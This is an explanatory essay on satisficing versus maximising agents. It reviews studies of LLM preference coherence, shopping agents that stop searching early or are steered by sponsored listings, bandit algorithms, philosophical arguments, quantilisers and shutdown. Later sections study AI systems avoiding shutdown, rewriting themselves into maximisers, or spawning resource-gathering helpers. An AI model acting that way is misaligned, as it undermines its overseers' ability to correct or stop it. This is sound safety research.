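Nardo argues that researchers need to study non-classical agents because training probably produces them. Nardo conjectures that a neural network is not a classical agent when training begins and becomes one gradually, probably after phases in which it follows some other rule.

The example with three actions supports only part of this. The initial policy ignores the rewards, and the final one maximises. In between, the probabilities are those of a maximiser that misjudges each reward by a random error, and the errors shrink as training continues. When the probability of the middle action peaks, the system still takes the worst action 19% of the time, which no better-than-average agent would do. This policy therefore passes through noisy maximisation rather than satisficing. A real network may behave differently, because it uses the same weights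 for many tasks and might learn a crude rule that works for most of them before it learns a precise one.

The post *Selection Theorems* proposes a research programme on what kinds of agents evolution, markets and machine learning tend to produce. Its leading examples are coherence theorems, which show that a strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility if no other strategy does better in every respect. These theorems describe the end point of selection, so they do not show what a half-trained network is like. Even at that end point, an agent with internal memory can have a strategy that no other beats in every respect while balancing several utility functions, with no single one that explains its choices.

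Researchers could test the conjecture directly by saving copies of one network throughout its training, offering each copy the same menus of three or more options, and checking which rule best fits its choices. No published study appears to have done this. The nearest evidence comes from comparing finished models of different sizes and abilities.

### Consistency with a utility function

*Utility Engineering* (2025) presented 23 language models with pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a preference cycle. A fitted utility function also predicted choices more accurately in larger models.

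Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, cycles were rarer in the more capable models (correlation −0.67). For a set of professional tasks, once the researchers excluded models that strongly tended to pick the option in one position, the correlation was only −0.25 and could easily be due to chance.

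These trends loosely fit Nardo's conjecture. But a small finished model is not equivalent to an early stage of a large one, and Wang and colleagues had no versions of their models from before the later stages of training.

The low rate of cycles counts against satisficers that choose at random between acceptable outcomes. If such an agent finds three outcomes equally acceptable, its choices between each pair form a cycle in two of the eight possible patterns, or 25% of the time. A model with a cycle rate below 1% can't be treating most outcomes as good enough and choosing between them at random. It could still be a satisficer that breaks ties consistently.

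Tests that offer only pairs of options cannot detect the better-than-average rule. When the average weights both options equally, only the better one is above it, so the rule picks the same option as maximisation. An agent that accepts any above-average option from a menu of ten would therefore pass as a maximiser.

A model's tendency to favour the option in one position may be a sign of satisficing. A satisficer that reads option A first will take A whenever it is good enough, so its bias towards A should be strong when both options are good and much weaker when A is poor. Wang and colleagues found a strong position bias in six of the 20 models, but they estimated the bias as a constant for each model. They could use the same data to check whether it grows with the quality of the options.

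*Utility Engineering* also tested models on open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option slightly more than 60% of the time. The remaining answers could come from satisficing, since a model might name the first good painting it retrieves. They could also come from errors in the fitted utilities or from a failure to retrieve the best painting.

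Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that such studies overstate how coherent the models are. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed this test.

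| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model was less coherent than the middle one in both conditions. The failures are poor evidence of satisficing, because a threshold produces long stretches in which improving the outcome changes nothing, and these pass the test. Random choices between acceptable options could produce small dips that fail the test, but so could any other noise. The gain from reasoning suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from too little computation.

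Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, reached a similar conclusion with gambles. Models complied more often with the axioms of expected utility when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B accepted a gamble almost exactly when its expected payoff exceeded the sure amount. An agent with capped payoffs, or one maximising its chance of reaching a target, would often refuse such gambles. So this model showed no sign of an aspiration level in simple choices with stated probabilities.

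Budget tests are harder to interpret. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reviews a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, divided budgets between two goods. Its average score on Afriat's index was above 0.997, higher than people achieve in comparable experiments. On Dziewulski's interpretation, such a score fits a consumer that notices improvements of about 0.3%. But a model that spent half its budget on each good, whatever the prices, would score a perfect 1. Andrews points out that the experiment used few budgets and only two goods, and that tests with more goods could reveal more violations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results also vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice.

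A wrong choice may also come from a wrong belief about the options. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) separates these causes by asking models for their beliefs as well as their decisions. The models it tested fell short of maximising expected utility. The method attributes their losses to factual errors or to preferences that differ from the user's, and has no separate category for satisficing.

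### Menus with an added option

A few tests offer more than two options. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers models that decide quickly without extended reasoning, describes work by Rajput and colleagues in which adding a decoy changed the scores of the existing options by 3–12%. A decoy should make no difference to an agent with a fixed threshold, and under the better-than-average rule it can matter only through its own payoff. The size of the change in scores also depended on how closely the decoy resembled the other options, which suggests ordinary context effects like those in Sasaki and Pratt's ants.

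A sharper test would be the one suggested earlier for people, adding very poor options to a menu, especially if the added options resembled none of the others. This test is convenient to run on language models because a researcher can ask about each menu in a new conversation and have the model mark every option it would accept.

### Doing less than one's best

A model may choose consistently without making a special effort to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, which predicted 94% of further choices. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, promising each time that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. They then compared the texts written for high-ranked and low-ranked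 outcomes.

Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about as often as chance. When the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, they preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time. The models could therefore write better than they did by default, so lack of ability cannot be the only reason for the ordinary quality of their work. This result does not show that the models stopped at a threshold. An experimenter could test for a threshold by asking a model to revise its text until satisfied and checking whether stopping depends on the quality reached.

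Wang and colleagues found another possible reason for stopping early. They gave models a choice between a short and a long version of the same task, and the models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. The difference was larger in more capable models. A system with this tendency might end a tedious search early, as a shopper might when searching takes a lot of effort.

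### Shopping agents that stop too soon

In a shopping task, researchers can see which products an agent inspected and where it stopped. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents bought services from other AI agents. The buyers accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of service. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. The researchers described this as "satisficing with the first acceptable offer". That description fits best if later offers were better, because a maximiser loses nothing by taking the first of several identical offers.

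When the buyers got 100 search results instead of 3, the total benefit to consumers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A buyer with a fixed threshold would reject any purchase worth less than that threshold, so the larger falls suggest that the models set their threshold very low or were confused. The researchers suspect that the extra results confused some models about which businesses to contact.

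*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Each request stated requirements, such as a price under $1,000, and asked for the best product in other respects, such as weight. Exactly one product met every requirement and was best in all the other respects. The agents shopped on an ordinary marketplace and on a biased copy that promoted other products through sponsored listings, delayed fees and similar devices. Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of runs on the ordinary marketplace and 17.3% on the biased one.

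In the hardest tasks, 2,112 products filled 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, set to reason at length, bought the best product in 90% of runs on the ordinary marketplace and in none of 50 runs on the biased one. In each of those 50 runs, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the requirements.

The researchers then changed how the agent worked while keeping the biased marketplace the same.

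| Change | Bought the best product |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Written record of what the user asked for | 6.7% |
| Written advice to search widely and check before buying | 13.3% |
| Tool for checking whether the search was complete | 66.7% |
| Both the record and the checking tool | 80% |

The model could find and recognise the best product even on the biased marketplace, so its failures came mostly from stopping too soon. Of these experiments, this one most clearly separates satisficing from lack of ability, although the agent may also have been poor at judging when a search is complete. The users had asked for the best product, so stopping early was a mistake from their point of view.

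However, the agents were not simple satisficers. Like the hungry students in the snack experiment, they stopped looking early but then chose among the products they had seen, instead of taking the first acceptable one. In another experiment, the request mentioned two equally important preferences, A and B, in varying order. When A came first, the agent bought the product that was best on A, among those it had inspected, in 45 of 50 runs. When B came first, it bought the one that was best on B in 41 of 50.

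The agents also did not apply one fixed threshold. The researchers moved an inferior product from its normal position to a sponsored slot near the top. In the normal position, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. In the sponsored slot, they opened it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. An agent applying a fixed threshold to the product's quality would have made the same decision in both positions.

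A model that appears to satisfice may instead be failing to explore well. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studied language models that choose which experiment to run next. The models relied too much on options that already looked good. This could be mistaken for satisficing, but the researchers concluded that the cause was "a competence gap rather than a preference". Giving the models an explicit estimate of their uncertainty only partly solved the problem.

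### Tasks with a target level

A satisficer and a maximiser should differ most when the goal is to reach a level rather than to get as much as possible. *SimulCost* (2026) uses a task close to this, in which language models choose settings for physics simulations, such as how finely to divide space and time. The result must reach a required accuracy, and finer settings take more computation.

Experts who read the models' reasoning and simulation logs found two opposite errors. Some models stopped as soon as a simulation reached the required accuracy, without checking whether settings that used less computation would also work. Others chose settings far finer than the task required. The first group resembled satisficers that ignore how much computation they use, and the second behaved as if extra accuracy always had value. The experts attributed both errors to poor judgement of when a result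 is good enough, so the errors are evidence of limited skill rather than of a settled choice rule.

An experimenter could isolate the choice rule by making higher output no harder to achieve. For example, a model could be asked to produce at least 100 units of something and offered three plans that require the same resources but yield exactly 100, 150 and 1,000 units. A satisficer with a threshold of 100 would accept any of the three, while a maximiser of output would accept only the 1,000-unit plan. Nobody appears to have published such a test on language models.

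### Algorithms that settle for a good-enough arm

Some researchers build satisficing into a system from the start, for example in algorithms for bandit problems. An algorithm's ordinary regret is how much it loses compared with always using the best arm. If the average payoff of arm i is mᵢ and the threshold is θ, its *satisficing regret* in a round is

max(θ − mᵢ, 0).

An algorithm has no satisficing regret while it uses any arm that reaches the threshold.

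Suppose three arms have average rewards of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.30, and the threshold θ is 0.70. The number of trials needed to tell two averages apart is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the difference between them. A maximiser has to distinguish 0.80 from 0.75, which takes on the order of 1/0.05² = 400 trials of each arm. A satisficer can use either of those two arms, and it needs far fewer trials to discover that the third falls below the threshold.

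The advantage of satisficing grows with time. A maximiser must keep trying arms that look worse, in case the best arm looks bad only because of early bad luck, and its regret over T rounds grows at least in proportion to log T. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) shows that satisficing regret can stay below a fixed limit however long the problem lasts. Once the algorithm settles on a good-enough arm, further results keep confirming that the arm is good enough, so the algorithm does not need to try others.

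A satisficing algorithm must keep checking the arm it uses. Suppose an algorithm tests the arms for a while and then commits to one permanently, with a 1% chance of choosing an arm that falls short by 0.2. Its expected satisficing regret is 0.002 per round, or 2,000 over a million rounds. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) gives this reason why testing and then committing cannot keep total regret constant, and presents an algorithm that does. Very large losses are also rare under the new algorithm, whereas in ordinary bandit problems, algorithms whose expected regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds must accept a greater risk of extreme losses.

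These guarantees require at least one arm to reach the threshold. If none does, every choice adds to the regret, so no algorithm can keep the total below a fixed limit.

Satisficing is also useful when there are too many arms to search. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) considers an unlimited supply of arms and an agent that values early payoffs more than late ones. Suppose one arm in twenty is good, one in a million is slightly better, and only about the next thousand rounds matter. The agent has almost no chance of finding one of the best arms, but it needs to examine only about twenty to find a good one. The paper bounds the satisficing regret in this setting and shows that no algorithm can do better in general, apart from minor factors.

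### Agents that aim for an aspiration

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues design agents that aim for a specified amount of something rather than the maximum. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the user specifies an aspiration set, such as a range of acceptable values for each of several quantities. The agent uses a model of its environment to find a policy whose expected totals fall within the set. Several policies usually qualify, and the agent chooses among them using further performance and safety criteria. It never combines the quantities into a single score.

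An example with one quantity shows how an agent can plan this way. It works in three steps:

1. For each action, calculate the lowest and highest expected total that the agent could still achieve afterwards.
2. Choose an action whose range contains the aspiration.
3. Give each situation that might follow its own aspiration, so that their average equals the original one.

Suppose the agent's aspiration is an expected total of exactly 9. Action A allows expected totals from 0 to 8, so the agent rules it out. Action B allows 6 to 18, and 9 is a quarter of the way along that range. B is equally likely to lead to a poor situation, which allows 2 to 10, or a rich one, which allows 10 to 26. The agent aims a quarter of the way along each of these ranges, at 4 in the poor situation and 14 in the rich one, which average 9. If the only options in the poor situation give totals of 2 and 10, the agent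 chooses the 10 with probability 1/4, for an expected total of 4.

The guarantee covers only the expected total, so a single run can end far from 9. An aspiration can also have an upper limit, so an agent may reject a payoff for being too high. The agent that Hedges and colleagues describe may do the same, because it stays within a fixed distance of an ideal outcome.

No expected-utility maximiser behaves this way. Suppose an agent aims for an expected payoff of exactly 10 and can choose a certain payoff of 0, 10 or 20, or an even gamble between 0 and 20. It accepts the certain 10 and the gamble and rejects the other two. An expected-utility maximiser values the gamble at the average of its values for 0 and 20, so it cannot prefer the gamble to both.

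Heitzig and colleagues compare their design with quantilisers and with decision transformers, networks trained to predict the actions that accompany a requested total reward. Both describe the goal by a single number, which the researchers consider too restrictive for many uses. Their own agent calculates its policy from an explicit model of the environment instead of learning it from rewards. Its non-maximising behaviour therefore comes from the design and is not evidence of what ordinary training produces.

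## Whether accepting less than the best is rational and stable

Designers can build agents that stop searching once an option reaches a set level, and people who find further searching too much effort have a good reason to do the same. Philosophers have disagreed about the harder case of an agent who declines a better option that would take no extra effort to get.

### Declining a better option

The philosopher Michael Slote thinks accepting less than the best can be rational. In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985), he imagines an office worker in mid-afternoon, neither hungry nor full, with a refrigerator of free snacks beside the desk. The worker would enjoy a snack and is not dieting, busy or saving an appetite for dinner, but declines one because things are fine as they are. Slote notes that this goes further than Simon, who wrote that a firm with several options above its aspiration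 level will choose the best one it knows of.

Perhaps a snack the worker doesn't want is not good for the worker at all. Slote replies with a larger example, in which a fairy-tale hero with a single wish asks for enough money to live comfortably for life. The hero can admit that more money would make him better off and still not care about having it. What a person wants can differ from what is good for them, as it does for someone who gives up their life to save others.

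The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that the hero has a reason to choose moderate wealth, since it is good enough, but no reason to choose it *in preference to* great wealth. Slote first answers that people often choose rationally without a reason to prefer what they choose, as when two equally good staircases lead to the same party. This answer is weak because the hero's options, unlike the staircases, are not equally good. Slote's better answer is that the hero has a reason to prefer moderate wealth, because great wealth is far more than he needs. This would not persuade a maximiser, but a reason can be good without persuading everyone, just as reasons for honesty can be good without persuading an egoist.

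*Rationality within Reason* (Schmidtz 1992) develops Pettit's objection. A house seller receives two satisfactory offers at the same time, $200,000 and $210,000, and prefers the larger. The seller can't justify taking the smaller offer by saying that it is satisfactory, because the larger one is too. Schmidtz proposes that a choice is rational only if the person did not recognise clearly better reasons for choosing something else. A commuter who grabs the nearest blouse meets this condition, since comparing blouses would waste her time. She would fail it if she compared two blouses, judged one clearly better and deliberately wore the other.

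Slote hardly disagrees about the house. He says in a footnote that a moderate seller with firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 need not turn down the higher offer. He objects only to striving for the extra money. The disagreement therefore concerns cases like the wish, where the person has no use for more.

Even there, Schmidtz allows people to choose the more moderate option because they prefer moderation. If a utility function only summarises choices, the hero may well have one that stops rising, or even falls, above a comfortable income. If utility measures well-being, he chooses less than the maximum. So the dispute is about whether rationality requires people to seek their own greatest well-being. Pettit's objection is convincing against someone who cares about the extra money and declines it anyway, but much less convincing against someone who doesn't care about it.

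Schmidtz also defends satisficing as a way of making life as a whole go better. A person who moved to a better house every month would keep going through the trouble and expense of moving and never enjoy the benefits. To benefit from a house, a job or a marriage, people have to stop looking for a better one for a while.

Sometimes there is no best option. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so fast that waiting one more day is always better. A maximiser never drinks the wine because they can never justify opening it, while a satisficer can open it once it is good enough. Schmidtz argues that choosing some day is rational, even though nobody could justify choosing that day over the next, because the only alternative is to wait forever.

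### Preventing a better outcome

Slote extends his view to ethics, suggesting that an act can be right if its consequences are good enough. Bradley (2006) formulates several versions of this idea in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* and argues that they all permit people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one.

Suppose ten swimmers are drifting safely to shore, and an outcome is good enough if at least eight survive. A rule that permits any good-enough outcome would let a bystander interfere so that only eight reach the shore. The same problem arises when people choose for themselves. With a fixed threshold of 7, the rule lets someone go to some trouble to reduce their own payoff from 10 to 8.

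Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, tries to avoid this by putting the threshold on effort instead of outcomes. Nobody has to exert more than a certain amount of willpower, but everyone must do as much good as they can with the effort they are willing to make. An act is permissible if no alternative does more good while needing either an acceptable amount of willpower or no more than the act itself. If the acceptable amount is 5, the rule gives these results:

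| Act | People saved | Willpower needed | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Interfere | 8 | 1 | No |
| Also rescue a second group | 15 | 9 | Yes |

Chappell measures willpower rather than money or other sacrifices because two equally expensive demands can differ in difficulty. Most people would find it hard to decide to give much of their savings to charity. Someone who had scheduled the same payment while sleepwalking, and had dreamed about it, might find it easier not to cancel it.

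Chappell's rule permits a worse outcome only when a better one would take too much effort. Within that limit the agent must still maximise, so the rule does not justify declining something better that is just as easy to get.

### When someone else writes the menu

The better-than-average rule violates property alpha, so if a client uses it, a letting agent can make a mediocre flat acceptable by adding hopeless ones to the list. We can calculate how many are needed.

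Suppose a menu has n options with a total payoff of T, and the letting agent wants the client to accept a flat worth m, which is below the average. Adding k flats worth b each, where b is less than m, makes it acceptable when m(n + k) ≥ T + kb, or

k ≥ (T − nm)/(m − b).

With flats worth 10, 9 and 4, the average is about 7.7, so the client rejects the flat worth 4. The formula gives k ≥ 11/4 for flats worth 0, so adding three of them makes the 4 acceptable by lowering the average to about 3.8. If the letting agent can find a flat worth −10, adding that one is enough. Any flat can be made acceptable in this way unless no worse flat can be found.

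The extra flats don't force the client to take the 4, because the 9 and the 10 are still acceptable. But if the client takes the first acceptable flat on the list, the letting agent can make them choose the 4 by putting it at the top.

A fixed threshold prevents this trick, but a client whose threshold is only 4 will accept the flat from the start. A client who uses the better-than-average rule can avoid the trick by choosing the reference distribution in advance, perhaps from all the flats let in the city last year, but may then find no flat acceptable.

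### Permitted to lose and bound to lose

A dealer can also exploit satisficers through a series of trades. Suppose an agent with a slack of 1 owns a painting worth 10. The dealer offers to swap it for one worth 9.2, and then that one for another worth 8.4. Each swap loses 0.8, which is within the slack, so the agent may accept both, although it could have kept the original painting by refusing. Further offers could reduce the value without limit.

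Suppose a dealer offers an agent a series of swaps, starting from a painting worth 10. An agent with a fixed threshold of 7 may accept worse paintings down to a value of 7, even if the 10 remains on offer throughout, but it goes no lower while something worth at least 7 is available. A better-than-average agent refuses to swap a painting for a worse one when those are the only two options. But if the dealer adds a worthless painting each time, which lowers the average, the agent may take the 9 from {10, 9, 0} and then the 8 from {9, 8, 0}.

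The agent could have refused all these trades, because its current painting was acceptable at every step. The rule therefore permits the agent to lose but does not force it to. The same is true of any rule that accepts exactly the options above some threshold. Under such a rule, the agent has to swap only when its current option is below the threshold, and since every acceptable option is above the threshold, that swap is always an improvement.

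Suppose an agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it starts with C, it will pay a little to get B, a little more to get A, and a little more to get C back, because at each step its preferences rule out keeping what it has. It ends up with C again and less money. Philosophers call this a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* requires the agent to know the whole decision problem in advance, so that ignorance cannot explain the loss. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz explain in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that foresight does not always protect such an agent, because some pumps work even on agents that reason backwards from the last trade.

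An agent that is permitted, but not required, to make losing swaps may still make them. If the agent with slack decides on each swap by tossing a coin, it makes both a quarter of the time, and a dealer can keep making offers until it does. The agent therefore needs a rule for choosing among acceptable options. The simplest is to keep what it has whenever that is acceptable, which prevents all the losses described here.

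Another solution is to choose a whole plan at the start. The agent with slack can keep the 10, swap once and end with 9.2, or swap twice and end with 8.4. It compares all three and rejects the last because it is 1.6 below the best. It must then stick to its plan, because if it reconsidered after the first swap, it would find 8.4 acceptable.

Planning helps the better-than-average agent less. Suppose the second menu is offered only if the agent takes the 9 from the first. The agent then has five possible plans, with payoffs of 10, 0, 9, 8 and 0, which average 5.4. A plan that ends with the 8 is acceptable because the worthless paintings lower the average over plans, just as they lower the average over options.

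### What coherence arguments require

AI safety researchers have often used the risk of exploitation to argue that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. Their first premise is that agents that can't be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies, which are worse than another available strategy. Their second is that advanced systems will avoid such strategies, so they conclude that these systems will behave like expected-utility maximisers. *Selection Theorems* relies on the first premise, but Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem establishes it.

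Thornley considers agents with incomplete preferences, such as a person who prefers neither a career in law nor one as a clarinettist to the other, even if the law career pays slightly more. This person might give up the better-paid law job for the clarinet, and then the clarinet for the ordinary law job, ending up with a worse-paid version of the job they first gave up. They can avoid this by never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one they have already turned down. Thornley argues that following this policy never requires such agents to act against their preferences.

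The policy also ensures that the agent with slack loses at most that slack to a dealer. The agent may trade the 10 for the 9.2, but it then refuses the 8.4 because it strictly prefers the 10 it gave up to the 8.4.

The classic money pump does not apply to this agent, whose preferences are intransitive but contain no cycle. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, discusses the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's attempt to extend the argument to such agents using lotteries. We can see the idea with three lotteries whose payoffs depend on which of three equally likely events occurs.

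| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| M | 9.2 | 8.4 | 10 |
| N | 8.4 | 10 | 9.2 |

With a slack of 1, the agent is indifferent between the payoffs of L and M in the first two events and prefers M's payoff in the third. If it prefers any lottery that is at least as good in every event and better in one, it prefers M to L. By the same reasoning, it prefers N to M and L to N. These strict preferences form a cycle, so a dealer can use the agent as a money pump by charging it a small fee for each swap.

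The agent can avoid the cycle by applying its slack to expected payoffs instead. All three lotteries have an expected payoff of 9.2, so it accepts any of them. It must then reject the principle behind its event-by-event comparison of the lotteries. Whether a constant slack makes an agent exploitable therefore depends on how the agent applies it to uncertain payoffs.

Coherence arguments do not count against some satisficers, because an agent that maximises its chance of reaching a threshold, or the expected value of a capped payoff, is already an expected-utility maximiser. If the threshold is 7, such an agent can trade a payoff of 10 for one of 7 without losing anything it values. Coherence arguments use an agent's own preferences as the standard, so they can't settle whether Slote's hero should care about the extra money. A reader of *Selection Theorems* makes the related point that the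 arguments need a further assumption, such as the existence of a resource, like money, that the agent does not value for its own sake.

The arguments also do not determine how an agent should reach its decisions. Clifton and a co-author, who work on AI safety, note that an agent can avoid sure losses by working out which plans are permissible and picking one, even if an observer could describe its choices as maximising expected utility.

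### Satisficers that become maximisers

A maximiser with a badly specified goal may go to extremes to get slightly more of what it was told to pursue. A satisficer seems safer because it can stop. In 2011, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer able to modify itself offers little protection. His satisficer accepts any plan whose expected payoff reaches a threshold. The argument has three steps:

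1. A maximiser always chooses the option with the highest expected payoff, while a satisficer sometimes chooses a lower one. Putting a maximiser in charge therefore leads to at least as high an expected payoff.
2. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches its threshold, it can also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser.
3. For an agent that can rewrite its own code, this may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan.

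The argument shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to the satisficer, but not required. The satisficer has no need to change if its current plan already reaches the threshold. Armstrong's conclusion therefore depends on the third step and on the satisficer preferring easy solutions.

One reader of the post described a situation in which the satisficer does have to change. Sally wants an expected payoff of at least 9 paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer, she would take the 9, so her expected payoff before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser, she would refuse the 9 and get 10, so her expected payoff would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it.

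Sally could reach the same result without rewriting herself by choosing a whole plan before the toss and keeping to it. The plan to refuse the first offer is acceptable because its expected payoff is 9. In this game she would act like a maximiser, because only the best plan reaches her threshold. With a threshold of 8.5, both plans would be acceptable, and she could still choose between them by her original tie-breaking rule.

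The argument also fails for a satisficer that caps each payoff. Suppose the cap is 9. One plan is certain to yield 20 paperclips, while another yields an astronomical number with probability 0.9 and otherwise none. A paperclip maximiser would take the gamble. The satisficer values the gamble at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the certain plan at 9, so it has a reason not to hand control to the maximiser. An agent that aims for an amount within a range, like the aspiration-based agents, has an even stronger reason, because a maximiser would overshoot the range.

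These agents may still cause harm in other ways. A reader of the post noted that an easy way to reach a modest goal may be to build a helper that gathers resources, and that the helper may carry on after the goal is reached. An agent required never to let its expected payoff fall below the threshold could comply by blinding itself or switching itself off, since it would then never learn anything that lowered its expectations.

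### Quantilisers

A satisficing rule determines which plans are acceptable, but not which of them the agent will carry out. If both a harmless plan and a dangerous one reach the threshold, the agent's safety depends on how it chooses between them. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposes choosing at random in a controlled way.

A quantiliser starts with a trusted distribution π over actions, such as how likely a competent person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by payoff, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and samples from these in proportion to π. With q = 1 it samples from π itself, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser among the actions that have some probability under π.

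Suppose a shop manager is equally likely to follow any of 10,000 plans, and the one with the highest recorded profit is a fraud. A maximiser of recorded profit would be certain to commit the fraud. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest recorded profit, so it commits the fraud with probability 1%. If the fraud would do $1 million of damage, the expected damage is $10,000 when the quantiliser chooses and $100 when the manager does.

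The damage increases by a factor of 100, or 1/q, which is the most it can. To see why, let Q(a) be the probability that the quantiliser takes action a. Restricting the choice to a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ π(a)/q. If c(a) is the cost of the action and is never negative,

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π(a)c(a).

The designer does not need to know how harmful each action is. No other method with the same guarantee has a higher expected payoff. The guarantee must hold even if only one action is harmful, whichever action that is, so no action a can have a probability above π(a)/q. The quantiliser gives the best actions as much probability as this limit allows.

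The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If a manager would commit a serious fraud one time in a hundred, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 might do so every time. The bound can also weaken over a series of decisions. Ten choices in a row with q = 1/2 can make a particular sequence up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. Choosing whole plans with a single q avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution over plans.

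The random sampling is essential, because an agent that accepts the same top 1% of plans but takes the easiest one could choose the fraud every time. Sampling from better-than-average plans does not give a fixed guarantee either. If the fraud's recorded profit is so high that no other plan reaches the average, this agent is certain to commit the fraud.

### Rules that keep options open

Another possible danger is the tendency to stay active and keep options open. Earlier work had shown that, for most goals, this is the best strategy for a maximiser. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli show that many other decision rules have a similar tendency. Turner had already argued this for satisficers in a 2021 post.

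Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 0 to the four outcomes. A maximiser shuts down only when shutting down has the payoff of 10, which happens in a quarter of the assignments.

A satisficer with a threshold of 7 that chooses at random between acceptable outcomes also shuts down 25% of the time on average, because shutting down is acceptable in half the assignments and the agent chooses it in half of those cases. The better-than-average rule gives the same result, because the average is 5.25 and the acceptable payoffs are again 10 and 7. Even an agent that always takes the worst outcome shuts down 25% of the time.

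All these rules respond only to payoffs and treat outcomes alike, so moving a payoff from one outcome to another moves the agent's choice with it. Turner and Tadepalli call rules that can be redirected in roughly this way "retargetable". If staying on leads to more outcomes than shutting down, more of the possible ways to assign payoffs to outcomes will lead a retargetable agent to stay on than to shut down.

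The result holds for most assignments of payoffs, but not necessarily for the goals that developers are likely to choose or that training is likely to produce. A developer might, for example, deliberately give shutdown a high payoff. The tendency is weaker than the word "power" may suggest, since an agent that ignores payoffs and chooses at random among the four outcomes also stays on 75% of the time.

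An agent can avoid the tendency by using shutdown as its anchor option, which makes shutdown always acceptable. If it chooses randomly among acceptable outcomes, it shuts down with probability 1, 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on whether shutdown has the highest, second-highest, third-highest or lowest payoff. The average of these probabilities is about 52%.

Designers can also tell a satisficer to shut down whenever shutting down is acceptable. With a threshold of 7, it then shuts down in 50% of the assignments, and with a threshold of 4 it does so in 75%. The same instruction would not change the maximiser's behaviour, because only one outcome is ever acceptable to it.
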